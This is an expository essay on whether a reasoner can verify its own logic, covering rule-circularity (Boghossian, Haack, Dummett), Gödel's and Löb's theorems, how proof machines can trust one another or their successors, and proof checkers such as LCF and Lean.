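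The observer can't avoid this circularity by appealing to experience either. Quine held that we have to test logic against experience, as we do physics, and that we could in principle revise it. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, find this shocking and ask how a principle such as modus ponens could count as refuted.

Boghossian's earlier objection was that Quine's method already uses logic. The method has scientists compare pairs, each made up of a theory and a logic, and choose the pair that best predicts what they observe. To choose, they must reason roughly like this: the best pair is the one that predicts these observations; this pair predicts them; so this pair is the best. Comparing pairs therefore can't justify all the basic laws of logic at once, because scientists need many of those laws to make the comparison.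 It might still settle a narrower dispute, such as whether quantum mechanics gives us reason to reject the distributive law.

So premise (4), that observers can't establish the reliability of their own reasoning without using it, looks right for modus ponens. If a rule-circular argument can never justify anything, it seems to follow that nobody can justify modus ponens. Boghossian thinks that nobody could then be entitled to use it either. But people reach this conclusion by deduction, so they would not be entitled to it. He regards this as a reason to reconsider rule-circular arguments.

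### Haack's parallel argument

The philosopher Susan Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction is no easier to justify than induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. People have long recognised that "induction has worked so far, so it will go on working" is an inductive argument. Haack pointed out that the usual justification of modus ponens has the same fault, and that a bad rule can be defended just as well. She called her bad rule modus morons. It is the inference that a charitable observer struggled with above, from "if P then L" and L to P. A version of her argument runs:

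1. Suppose that L is true and "if P then L" is true.
2. Since L is true, it is also the case that if "if P then L" is true, L is true.
3. By the truth table, if P is true, then if "if P then L" is true, L is true.
4. So P is true.

The first three lines contain no mistakes, and line 3 correctly states why modus ponens works. But the step to line 4 is modus morons. If we write W for the conditional in line 2, then line 3 is "if P is true, then W", and in line 4 we infer "P is true" from this and W.

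Haack used modus morons to show that a rule's ability to support itself is poor evidence for the rule. Sascha Bloch and colleagues argue in *Deviant Rules* that methods from natural deduction can answer her challenge. In natural deduction, each logical word has rules for introducing it into a proof and rules for drawing conclusions from it. Haack replied in *The Grounds of Logic*, more than forty years after she introduced modus morons, that she never thought it was a good rule, which is why she gave it that name.

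Modus morons does differ from modus ponens in one obvious way, because anyone who can give Haack's argument for it can infer any statement from any other. Line 2 of that argument depends on another inference, from "L is true" to a conditional that ends with "L is true". Someone who accepts both this inference and modus morons can start from L, infer "if P then L", and then infer P from that conditional and L, whatever P is. They can therefore also prove that modus morons is invalid. Modus ponens doesn't have this result when combined with the other rules of propositional logic.

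This is a good reason to reject modus morons, but only for people who object to proving contradictory things, and they find the contradiction by reasoning. It doesn't refute premise (4), but it does show that rules can fail a test that we carry out by using them. An observer who relied on modus morons when checking M would also illustrate premise (3), that a verdict is worth no more than the reasoning behind it, because their approval would be worthless however many problems they had checked.

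### Persuading a doubter and explaining a practice

The British philosopher Michael Dummett thought that whether a rule-circular argument is any good depends on who it is for. In a 1991 passage that Boghossian quotes, Dummett says that circularity undermines an argument meant to persuade someone who really doubts the rule. A philosopher who asks why we are entitled to reason by modus ponens usually has no such doubt. They want an explanation, and they can accept one that uses the rule.

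According to *To Explain Deduction* (2017), Dummett distinguished several levels of justification, and at the deepest level the task is to explain deduction more than to justify it. The explanation has to show how deduction can be both legitimate, so that the conclusion is true if the premises are, and useful, so that people can learn something new from it.

Dummett's distinction fits the case of someone checking M, who usually doubts M but not modus ponens. They can use modus ponens to test whether M is reliable, just as they can measure a shelf with a tape measure they have no reason to doubt. If they begin to doubt modus ponens too, neither the truth-table argument nor any check of M that depends on modus ponens will reassure them.

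Boghossian isn't sure what it would mean to explain why a logical law is true. One possible explanation is that we made it true by adopting a convention. Because there are infinitely many logical truths, the convention would have to be general. It might be that whenever two statements are related to a third as the premises of modus ponens are to its conclusion, they imply it. To apply this convention to a particular case, we note that the statements are related in that way and conclude that the first two imply the third. This step uses modus ponens, so the convention can't be what makes modus ponens valid. This is an old objection of Quine's, and it closely resembles Carroll's regress. It is a strong objection to conventions, but Dummett's explanation may not need them. He could describe how the meaning of "if" and the practice of inferring fit together without claiming that people created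 the law.

*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) treats logical rules as means to an end, so asking whether a logic is justified makes sense only once we have said what we want from it. Someone checking M usually wants not to be led from truths to falsehoods. Modus ponens serves that purpose, unlike modus morons. But we still have to use deduction to show that modus ponens serves it, so this approach clarifies the question without making premise (4) false.

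### Boghossian's defence of some rule-circular arguments

Boghossian separates being disposed to reason by a rule from believing that the rule is valid. A child may reason by modus ponens without having any concept of validity. He argues that a person can be entitled to use a rule before justifying the belief that it is valid, and can then use the rule to justify that belief.

Using a rule to justify itself needs some limit, because otherwise anyone could justify anything. Boghossian discusses a rule that allows people to infer "all snow is white" from any statement. Its defender supposes P, uses the rule to infer that all snow is white, and concludes that if P is true, all snow is white. Since P could be any statement, the rule always seems to preserve truth.

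A second example is "tonk", a connective that Arthur Prior invented. One rule allows us to infer "A tonk B" from A, and another allows us to infer B from "A tonk B". Together, they allow us to infer any statement from any other, as modus morons and its companion do. Someone who already reasons with these rules can also construct an argument that they are valid.

Boghossian proposes that people are entitled to use a rule if it really does fix the meaning of one of their words, and that only such rules can support themselves. He thinks "if" gets its meaning from its role in certain inferences, very likely including modus ponens. A person with no disposition to make those inferences could not even have the thought "modus ponens is valid", and so would have nothing to doubt.

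The rule about snow fails because inferring "all snow is white" from any premise has nothing to do with what "all" means. The tonk rules fail because no truth table can satisfy both of them, so they don't give "tonk" a meaning. When A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

If this is right, premise (5) is false as a general rule. The observer can legitimately use modus ponens without having verified it first, and a check of M that relies on it can be a real one. Premise (4) still holds but is less damaging, because an observer can use modus ponens to learn something about modus ponens. Boghossian adds that a rule-circular argument can fail, unlike an argument that has its conclusion among its premises, and that it uses the rule only a few times to reach a result about every possible use. But the argument must also generalise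 from an arbitrary P and L to all statements, and the observer has to be entitled to that step as well.

Nobody has settled which rules fix meanings, as Boghossian himself admits. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be a counterexample to modus ponens. Before the American presidential election of 1980, it was reasonable to believe these two statements:

- If a Republican wins, then if it isn't Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson.
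- A Republican will win.

But it was not reasonable to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. The Democrat Jimmy Carter was well ahead of Anderson, a Republican running as an independent. McGee understands "if" as well as anyone, and he rejects some instances of modus ponens. This is evidence that a person can know what "if" means without being willing to make every such inference. It doesn't undermine the observer's standard for M, because the truth table defines M's "if … then". But it weakens the general argument that anyone who uses a word to mean "if" is thereby entitled to modus ponens.

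Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, agree that people can't be required to justify every rule they use non-circularly, then every rule used in that justification, and so on. But they think it isn't enough to say that justification must stop somewhere and that a basic rule is a plausible place, because this doesn't explain why it may stop at modus ponens but not at modus morons. Boghossian's appeal to meaning is one attempt to explain the difference.

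Boghossian accepts that no such justification will persuade a determined sceptic. If we tell the sceptic that anyone who rejects modus ponens must mean something else by "if", they can deny it, and we would need modus ponens to argue the point. He concludes that we can have a good reason to believe something without being able to use it to persuade someone who doubts it. He thinks the same is true of our reasons for believing in other minds and the external world. If verification had to convince every possible doubter, nobody would ever have verified anything.

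### Rules that are reliable without proof

Externalists about justification, such as Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. Modus ponens always leads from true premises to a true conclusion, so a person who uses it to reason from justified beliefs can be justified in the conclusion, even if they don't know how to prove the rule valid with a truth table.

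Externalists can accept premise (3), since a more reliable observer gives a more valuable verdict, and they can also accept (4). But they reject (5) because, in their view, the observer's reasoning has to be reliable but nobody has to verify it first. They can also reply to Haack that although the arguments for modus ponens and modus morons look alike, only the first uses a rule that preserves truth, so only the first can justify its conclusion.

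But a defender of modus morons could say the same about their own rule. They would be wrong, but externalism gives them no way to discover this. It explains what would justify an observer's verdict, without proving that any actual observer meets that condition.

Users can test M and look inside it, so it would be careless to rely on it for anything important without doing so, just as it would be with the boiler inspector's uncalibrated gauge. Some externalists might reply that if M is reliable, users can believe its verdicts even if no one has examined it, because a reliable process needs no proof. The charge of carelessness doesn't apply to the observer's reasoning as a whole, although observers can and should check for particular slips.

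### Checking a person, and learning from the machine

The central argument and the difficulties about translation and justification apply to people as much as to M. A teacher marking a student's proof has to assume that the student means the usual things by "if" and "not". If the student asks how the teacher knows that modus ponens is valid, the teacher can only offer the truth-table argument or say that justification stops here.

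The practical differences between a student and a machine don't all favour the student. The student grew up speaking the teacher's language, so the teacher can be more confident about what the words mean. But the student may also have learned a mistake from the teacher, or from the book the teacher learned from, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A machine that other people designed in a different way is less likely to share that mistake, so its agreement can be stronger evidence.

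When an observer uses their own logic to check M, their argument is rule-circular in the strict sense only if it concludes that one of the rules they used is valid. Usually the conclusion is about M, for example that it accepts only valid inferences, and M can still fail the check.

An observer can also use their own logic to discover that they, rather than M, made a mistake. Suppose they enter the premises "if the pump is running, the light is on" and "the pump is not running", with the conclusion "the light is off". They expect M to print "follows", but it prints "does not follow". They go back to the truth table and find the row where the pump is off and the light is on. Both premises are true there and the conclusion is false, so M was right.

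An observer using this kind of check would miss a mistake that they share with M. If both treated that inference as valid, the observer would have had no reason to go back to the table. The observer would be more likely to find the mistake if M also had to show how it reached its verdict, because they could then check each step.

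## Whether the machine could verify itself

A machine might be able to verify that it reasons logically even though an outside observer cannot, because it would not have to translate its own signs and could hold a complete copy of its own program.

M can't try to verify itself, because it handles only propositional logic, which can't express the claim that every inference M accepts is valid. To express such a claim, a machine needs a language that can describe proofs. Suppose another machine, N, proves theorems in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a formal system for the whole numbers. PA's axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and $n+1$ has it whenever $n$ does, then every number has it. N prints a sentence only after finding a proof of it in PA.

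PA's sentences are about numbers, but in 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to use them to describe proofs. He gave every sentence and every proof a number. Calculation can then show whether one number encodes a proof of the sentence encoded by another, and PA can express this calculation. So "some number encodes a proof of A" is a sentence of arithmetic, written Pr(A). A system that proves a contradiction also proves 0 = 1, so PA can express its own consistency as "not Pr(0 = 1)".

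PA can't express its own soundness in one sentence, because no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetic sentences, as Alfred Tarski proved in 1933. N can only approximate the claim with a separate sentence, "if Pr(A), then A", for each sentence A.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

A consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can't prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and PA has more than enough arithmetic for it to apply. Dan Willard described much weaker consistent systems that do prove their own consistency, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product.

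In 1955, Martin Löb published a more general theorem, which holds for PA and for any formal system that includes it:

*If PA proves "if Pr(A), then A", then PA proves A.*

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's when A is 0 = 1:

1. Suppose PA proves its own consistency, "not Pr(0 = 1)".
2. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so PA also proves "if Pr(0 = 1), then 0 = 1".
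3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves 0 = 1.
4. PA also proves that 0 and 1 are different, so PA is inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about Pr:

- (a) If PA proves A, then PA proves Pr(A), because PA can carry out the calculation that confirms the proof.
- (b) PA proves "if Pr(if A then B) and Pr(A), then Pr(B)", because putting the two proofs together and adding a step of modus ponens gives a proof of B.
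- (c) PA proves "if Pr(A), then Pr(Pr(A))", because the reasoning behind (a) is itself arithmetic that PA can carry out.

It also uses a sentence S that refers to itself. For any A, Gödel's numbering makes it possible to construct an S that PA proves equivalent to "if Pr(S), then A", much as a programmer can write a program that prints its own text.

Now suppose PA proves "if Pr(A), then A". Then it also proves each of these lines:

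1. If S, then if Pr(S), then A. (This is half of the equivalence.)
2. If Pr(S), then Pr(if Pr(S), then A). (PA has a proof of line 1 by (a), and (b) lets it combine that proof with a proof of S.)
3. If Pr(S) and Pr(Pr(S)), then Pr(A). (From line 2, using (b) again.)
4. If Pr(S), then Pr(Pr(S)). (This is (c).)
5. If Pr(S), then Pr(A). (From lines 3 and 4.)
6. If Pr(S), then A. (From line 5 and what we supposed.)
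7. S. (Line 6 is equivalent to S.)
8. Pr(S). (PA has just proved S, so (a) applies.)
9. A. (From lines 6 and 8.)

The argument resembles an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, the pump is running", which seems to prove that the pump is running. Löb's sentence mentions proof instead of truth, so nothing follows about A until line 6, which uses the assumption that PA can prove "if A is provable, then A".

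PA proves "if Pr(A), then A" only for sentences A that it also proves. For example, if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove the false sentence 3 × 5 = 35, so "if Pr(3 × 5 = 35), then 3 × 5 = 35" is true. But PA can't prove this conditional, since by Löb's theorem it would then prove 3 × 5 = 35. Similarly, N can't first establish that any PA proof of an unsolved conjecture would be correct and then search for one. If it did the first step, PA would already have a proof of the conjecture.

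Premise (4) of the central argument was that observers can't establish the reliability of their own reasoning without using it. N's limit is stricter, because even with all its own reasoning it can't establish that everything it proves is true.

### What a machine's report about itself is worth

If PA is sound, every sentence of the form "if Pr(A), then A" is true, but N can't prove all of them. This isn't evidence that N is unsound, because every sound system with this much arithmetic has the same limitation.

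Success would be much more worrying than failure, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. If N ever printed "PA is consistent", its users should conclude that PA is inconsistent or that N has broken down. This is worse than Reid's example of asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man can say yes.

A consistent system can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. An example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is this new system, because a contradiction in it would give us a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new system proves that it is inconsistent, because it contains all of PA's axioms and proves that PA is inconsistent.

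N can still examine parts of its own reasoning. PA has infinitely many axioms, because it needs a separate induction axiom for each property, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them. For any finite list of its axioms, PA can prove that the list is consistent. So after finding a proof, N could show that the axioms it used are consistent, but it can't combine these results into a single proof that covers all the axioms. N could also prove that a truth-table program like M's gives the right verdict for every problem in propositional logic, because that proof requires far less than all of PA.

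### Asking a stronger system

Mathematicians can use a stronger system, such as ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, to prove that PA is sound. In ZFC, they can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, then prove that PA's axioms are all true and that its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. Everything PA proves is therefore true. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA doesn't prove it, so PA is consistent.

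But ZFC includes PA's arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem applies to ZFC as well. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, and proving it requires a still stronger system. The same thing happens on a smaller scale if we add to PA every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A". The new system can prove that PA is consistent but can't prove its own consistency.

Someone who seriously doubted PA probably wouldn't find ZFC reassuring, since it assumes much more about infinite sets. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA's consistency using a much weaker arithmetic plus one induction principle that PA can't prove. So an outsider's system must contain something that PA lacks, but it doesn't have to be stronger than PA in every respect.

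The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* emphasises that provability is always relative to some formal system. Gödel's theorem limits what N can prove about PA in PA, but it sets no such limit on an observer who accepts ZFC, so the observer is better placed than the machine on this point. However, if the observer's own reasoning amounts to working in ZFC, they still can't prove that all of it is sound.

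### A lemma on another machine's display

*Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which N might have to judge another machine that reasons exactly as N does. N comes across an automated prover and carefully establishes that it also works in PA and displays a lemma only after proving it. The prover is now displaying a lemma, A, that would be very useful to N.

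N can conclude that A is provable in PA, but it can't in general infer A from this, because PA doesn't prove "if Pr(A), then A" unless it also proves A. So N can accept A from a proof it checks itself, but not in general from a proof it has only shown to exist, even though both proofs follow the same rules.

If the prover also displays the proof, N can go through the lines itself and so prove A. For any particular number $p$, PA can prove "if $p$ is the number of a proof of A, then A". If $p$ is the number of such a proof, PA proves A. If it isn't, PA can show this by calculation, and the statement is true because its first part is false. But PA can't go from "there is a proof of A" to A. If PA is sound, N could also find a proof by searching through possible proofs in order of length, but this might take far longer than anyone is willing to wait.

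N can face the same problem with its own past work. A commenter on the post imagines a program that finds a proof, records only "a proof of X exists" on the hard drive, and shuts down. When it restarts and reads the note, it is in the same position as N in front of the display. If the program had saved the whole proof, it could check the proof again.

The post discusses the mathematician Nik Weaver's proposed way around the problem. Under his rule, N may perform an action if it proves that the action is safe, or that its safety is provable, or that this provability is itself provable, and so on. If N can prove that A makes an action safe and it sees A on the display, it can prove that "the action is safe" is provable, so it may act.

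This works only if N can determine how many times "it is provable that" applies. Suppose the other prover also follows Weaver's rule and displays A after establishing it at any level. N can then infer only that A is provable at some level, which isn't enough. N can use A if the display also shows the number of levels.

The post defends N's caution with a story about a young mathematician who believes a theorem because her thesis advisor told her it was true. She has established that her advisor reasons by the same system as she does. But the advisor believed it because of her own advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Each claims to have proved the theorem, but nobody ever has. A displayed number would prevent this. If a prover accepts A because another display showed A with the number 1584, it has to show at least 1585. The number gets smaller at each step back, so the chain must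 end with someone who actually proved A.

Real chains of advisors are finite, but the story illustrates a mathematical point. If a system had an axiom that everything it proves is true, it would accept results passed along an endless chain, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

Another commenter objected that real machines make mistakes, and that even a tiny chance of error would undermine both the difficulty and Weaver's solution. The post's author agreed that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities, but thought that some lessons from deductive logic would probably carry over. Someone in the comments also suggested trusting a result less the more times it has been passed on, and asking for the proof itself every so often. This seems sensible for most practical purposes, and it doesn't require the machine to prove anything about its own soundness.

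### Machines that build their successors

The same difficulty arises when a machine has to decide whether to build a new version of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They considered agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose N wants to build a faster successor that will also take an action only after proving in PA that the action is safe. N can't predict which actions the successor will choose, so it needs to prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, N can't prove this in general. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

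N could avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker system. Suppose N's system can prove the soundness of PA with nine extra layers, where each layer adds the statement that everything below it is sound. N can then approve a successor that uses PA with those nine layers, which can approve one that uses eight, and so on. But each machine can prove less than the one that built it, and the eleventh successor would need a system weaker than PA.

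Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were interested in proof because small risks accumulate over many modifications. If each modification had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand modifications would be about 63%. Proofs don't add a new risk at each step, provided their axioms are true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle in logical systems, but said these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve its own modifications.

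Yudkowsky said that the work was very far from how a realistic AI would operate. He compared it to explaining how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess, which is a long way from building a good chess program but shows that someone understands the problem. One critic replied in the comments that AI has so many possible designs that work on any one of them is very unlikely to be relevant. The objection is partly fair if the work is treated as a plan for building safe machines, but it doesn't affect the mathematical point, which applies to any machine that accepts only what it can prove in a system like PA.

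### A belief outside the system

People rely on PA without first deriving its soundness from PA, and perhaps a machine could too. On this proposal, N would believe that whatever PA proves is true, but would hold this belief outside PA instead of adding it as an axiom. N would then accept a PA proof from any source and could use the lemma on the display straight away.

The objection is that N's belief that PA is sound doesn't let N verify itself. If N reasons from this belief, it is working in a stronger system, PA plus the belief that PA is sound. The belief lets N trust a machine that uses only PA, but not one that also reasons from the belief, as N does. If N instead took as an axiom that PA *together with this very axiom* is sound, Löb's theorem implies that its system would be inconsistent.

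A defender can answer that N doesn't need to trust the other machine's beliefs, because it only uses that machine to produce proofs in PA. This is a good answer for the display, but it doesn't help with a successor that is supposed to do everything N does, including accepting lemmas from displays. It also leaves N's extra belief unverified, though people are in the same position.

Another approach is to settle for probabilities instead of proof. Logical induction, a procedure that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it finds more proofs. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

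Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this procedure comes to rely on its own future probabilities. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a sentence a probability above 90%, it gives that sentence a probability of at least about 90% now. It also learns to give a high probability to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a certain length, even when that length grows very fast. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because giving a sentence a high probability is not the same as proving it.

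The guarantee holds only in the long run and doesn't specify how long that takes. On any particular day, the procedure's probabilities might still be poor. Garrabrant and colleagues had to use ordinary mathematics to prove that the procedure would come to deserve this trust, so anyone who relies on the result has to trust that mathematics.

### Knowing the program without knowing that it is truthful

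Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, shows that a machine can know its own program completely without knowing whether the program is truthful. He considers idealised machines that know arithmetic, can reason about their own knowledge, and know everything that follows logically from what they know.

Logicians had already shown that no such machine can know both which program it is and that everything it knows is true. Löb's theorem suggests why. If the machine knows that it is program number 500, it can replace "I know A" with the arithmetical statement "program 500 outputs A". If it also knows that everything it knows is true, then it knows "if program 500 outputs A, then A" for every A. By Löb's theorem, it would then output every sentence, including 0 = 1.

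Tim Carlson proved in 2000 that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, as long as it doesn't know which one. Alexander constructed a machine that knows which program it is but doesn't know that it is truthful. For each number $n$, he wrote a list of axioms that includes "I know A exactly when program $n$ outputs A". These axioms would be false for most $n$, but a standard theorem about programs guarantees that for some $n$, program $n$ outputs exactly what follows from list $n$. A machine that uses this list is right about its own code.

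Alexander then proved that everything this machine knows is true. The machine can't know this about itself, so here an outsider can establish something the machine can't, even though both know its program exactly.

His results on several machines make the same point. If the machines are arranged in an order in which no chain goes down forever, they can all know the program of every machine, including their own, and each can also know that all the machines below it are truthful. In a row of three, the third can know that the first two are truthful and the second can know that the first is, but none can know this about itself. If some chain does go down forever, like the endless line of thesis advisors, no machines can have all this knowledge and also know some basic facts about infinite orderings.

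### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, used a similar argument to prove a theorem about AI systems and the people who rely on them. They define three properties of a system that answers questions but may also reply "don't know":

- It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
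- A group of people *trust* it if they all assume that it is accurate.
- It is a *human-level reasoner* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three.

The simplest version of the proof concerns a system, A, that always gives the same answer to the same question and never runs for ever. People ask it whether various programs always stop. Someone then writes a program that does the following:

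1. Run A on this very program.
2. If A answers "it always stops", loop for ever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answers that the program always stops, the program loops forever and A is wrong. If A answers that it doesn't always stop, the program stops and A is also wrong. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", and then the program stops. People who assume A is accurate can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but A can never give that answer.

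In this simple case nobody needs to trust A, because anyone can run the program and watch it stop. Trust matters in the full proof, which also covers systems that use random choices or may run for ever. The program in that proof, Q, takes as input another program, P, and a supposed record of A's working. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, Q runs P on the same input and then outputs something different from P's result. Otherwise Q stops at once. If A is accurate, P does stop, so Q always stops. But if A could ever reach this verdict about Q, someone could give Q its own text and the record of that verdict as input. Q's output would then have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

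Testing can't establish that this program always stops, because it has infinitely many possible inputs. People can prove it only by assuming that A is accurate. Without that assumption, A's silence doesn't count against its being a human-level reasoner.

How much the theorem shows depends on its definitions of trust and human-level reasoning. Trusting A here means assuming that it is accurate, which people might do after a proof, after some tests, or for no good reason. If A were in fact inaccurate, the same people could write out the same argument and reach a false conclusion. So they can prove what A can't only by assuming that A is accurate. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, because one unsolved problem disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that A could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

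Retraining A to answer correctly about this program would produce a different system, A′, and someone could write a new program that refers to A′. Letting A give probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either. If A always finishes and its probabilities must be within 0.25 of the true ones, then A has to decline to answer about some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

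One version of the theorem concerns speed. Suppose a program queries A about whether the program itself will stop within a trillion steps, then stops if A answers no and keeps running otherwise. If A answered no quickly, the program would stop well within the limit and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore can't give that answer until almost a trillion steps have passed, but a person who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time. This version applies to machines with a deadline, so it is closer to practice, though users rarely ask a machine about programs that query that same machine.

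The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew a much bolder conclusion from Gödel's work. They argued that human reasoning must go beyond anything a machine can do, because people can see the truth of sentences that a given machine can't prove. A common reply is that people see only a conditional, that such a sentence is true if the machine's system is consistent. PA can prove the corresponding conditional about its own consistency, so N can prove it too. To conclude that the sentence is true, people also have to know that the system is consistent, and they might have no way of knowing this about a system that captured all of their own mathematical reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from Lucas and Penrose and don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

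A person can be in A's position too. Anna can't truthfully say "Anna will never say this sentence", but if she never says it, her colleagues can say it truthfully. This gives them no general advantage over her in logic, since she can say the corresponding sentence about any of them.

So if the observer has good reason to think A is accurate, they can prove something about A that A can't report. The theorem doesn't show how the observer could get such a reason. Panigrahy and Sharan don't require A to prove its answers. If A gave proofs, users could check each one and accept that answer without assuming anything about A's other answers.

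## Checking the proof instead of the machine that found it

A certificate is a record that comes with an answer and lets people check the answer without trusting its source. M prints only verdicts, but its makers could change it to print a certificate with each one. For "does not follow", the certificate would be a row of the truth table in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Even with a hundred letters, a row has only a hundred entries, so an observer can check it by hand. For "follows", the certificate would be a proof that users can check.

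The observer then doesn't need to know whether M is logical. M might have guessed or copied its answer, but the verdict is correct if the row or the proof is. A company's signed statement that it has checked M's proof would not be a certificate in this sense, because it helps only people who trust the company.

### A proof of five lines and its checker

Write "A → B" for "if A then B". Take a formal system whose only rule is modus ponens and which has two kinds of axiom, where A, B and C can be any statements:

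- **K:** A → (B → A)
- **S:** (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

In this system, even P → P needs a proof:

1. P → ((P → P) → P) (K, with P for A and P → P for B)
2. (P → ((P → P) → P)) → ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P)) (S, with P for A, P → P for B and P for C)
3. (P → (P → P)) → (P → P) (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2)
4. P → (P → P) (K, with P for both A and B)
5. P → P (modus ponens, from lines 4 and 3)

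Few people would think of starting with line 1, but a proof checker only has to go through the lines in order and follow these instructions:

1. If the line cites K or S, make the stated replacements in the axiom and compare the result with the line, symbol by symbol.
2. If the line cites modus ponens and two lines, make sure that both come earlier and that one of them consists of the other, an arrow and the current line.
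3. If a comparison fails, or the line cites anything else, reject the proof.
4. After the last line, accept the proof if that line is the statement to prove.

A programmer could write this checker in about a dozen lines of code. Suppose someone tries to shorten the proof by writing P → P as line 4 and citing K. The checker rejects the line, even though P → P is true, because it is not an instance of K. With P for both A and B, K gives P → (P → P). If line 4 instead cites line 5 as its source, the checker rejects that too, because line 5 comes later.

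The observer has to show only once that the checker is sound. K could be false only if A were true and B → A false, but B → A is true whenever A is. A similar argument works for S, and modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. So every statement the checker accepts is true in every row of its truth table, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

### The LCF design and the de Bruijn criterion

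Nobody wants to write long proofs like this by hand, so people use a proof assistant, a program that helps them write formal proofs and checks them. Pollack (1997) points out in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* that users usually write a script, not a derivation. The script names search procedures that the proof assistant runs to find the actual steps. These procedures can be long and complicated. Pollack repeats a remark by the computer scientist J Moore that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe everything checked by an early prover called NQTHM would have done better to read all the proofs than the prover's code, because the code was longer.

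To avoid this, designers put the rules of the formal system in a kernel, a small part of the proof assistant that checks every proof step. The search procedures can then contain mistakes without making the proof assistant unsound.

The British computer scientist Robin Milner and his colleagues found a way to enforce this in the 1970s, in a proof assistant called LCF. Many programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text. Milner's language let him add a type for theorems, and only the kernel could create anything of that type. For the system with K and S, the kernel would need three functions. Two would produce instances of the axioms, and the third would take the theorems A and A → B and return the theorem B. A search procedure can call these functions in any order. If it has a bug, it may find nothing or prove something useless, but the language rejects any program that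 tries to use ordinary text as a theorem.

This design also saved memory. Milner's previous system, at Stanford, stored every step, and long proofs filled the computer's memory. In LCF, once the kernel has created a theorem, the program can discard the steps that led to it. But then there may be no proof to give to someone who wants to check the theorem, and they have to run the script again on the same software.

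In the late 1960s, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began Automath, a system that wrote proofs out in full so that a separate program could check them. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proofs that a small independent program can check, ideally one so simple that sceptical users could write it themselves. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (Nawaz, Malik and colleagues, 2019) compares more than 40 provers on features that include this criterion.

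Pollack recommends reading and understanding a simple checker, then letting it check the full derivation. He was answering Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who objected in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust an ordinary proof gradually, as more people examine it, but can only take a machine-checked proof on blind faith or disbelieve it. Pollack replies that different people can write their own checkers and run them on the same proof, so trust in a formal proof can grow gradually too.

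Lean, a proof assistant Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, has a small kernel and stores full proofs, so checkers written by other people can verify them.

### Pollack's two questions

Pollack imagines someone handing over computer files and saying they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He asks separately whether the text is a derivation in the stated formal system and whether the statement it derives is really Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof checker can answer the first question, but no program can answer the second, because that requires comparing a formal statement with what people mean, which isn't a formal text.

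The observer can answer this question without reading most of the proof. They need to read the final statement, any assumptions the proof makes, and the definitions the statement depends on, along with any definitions those rely on. They can skip the other definitions and the intermediate results, because the checker has checked that the proof uses them correctly.

The definitions can still surprise a reader. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, defines any number divided by zero as zero, which is convenient and harmless to people who know about it. Lean therefore accepts a proof that $1/x = 0$ has a solution, $x = 0$. The proof is correct, but a reader who assumed the usual meaning of division would think Lean had proved something false. Pollack adds that people read a statement as it appears on the screen, while the checker works with an internal version, so readers also depend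 on the software that translates between the two.

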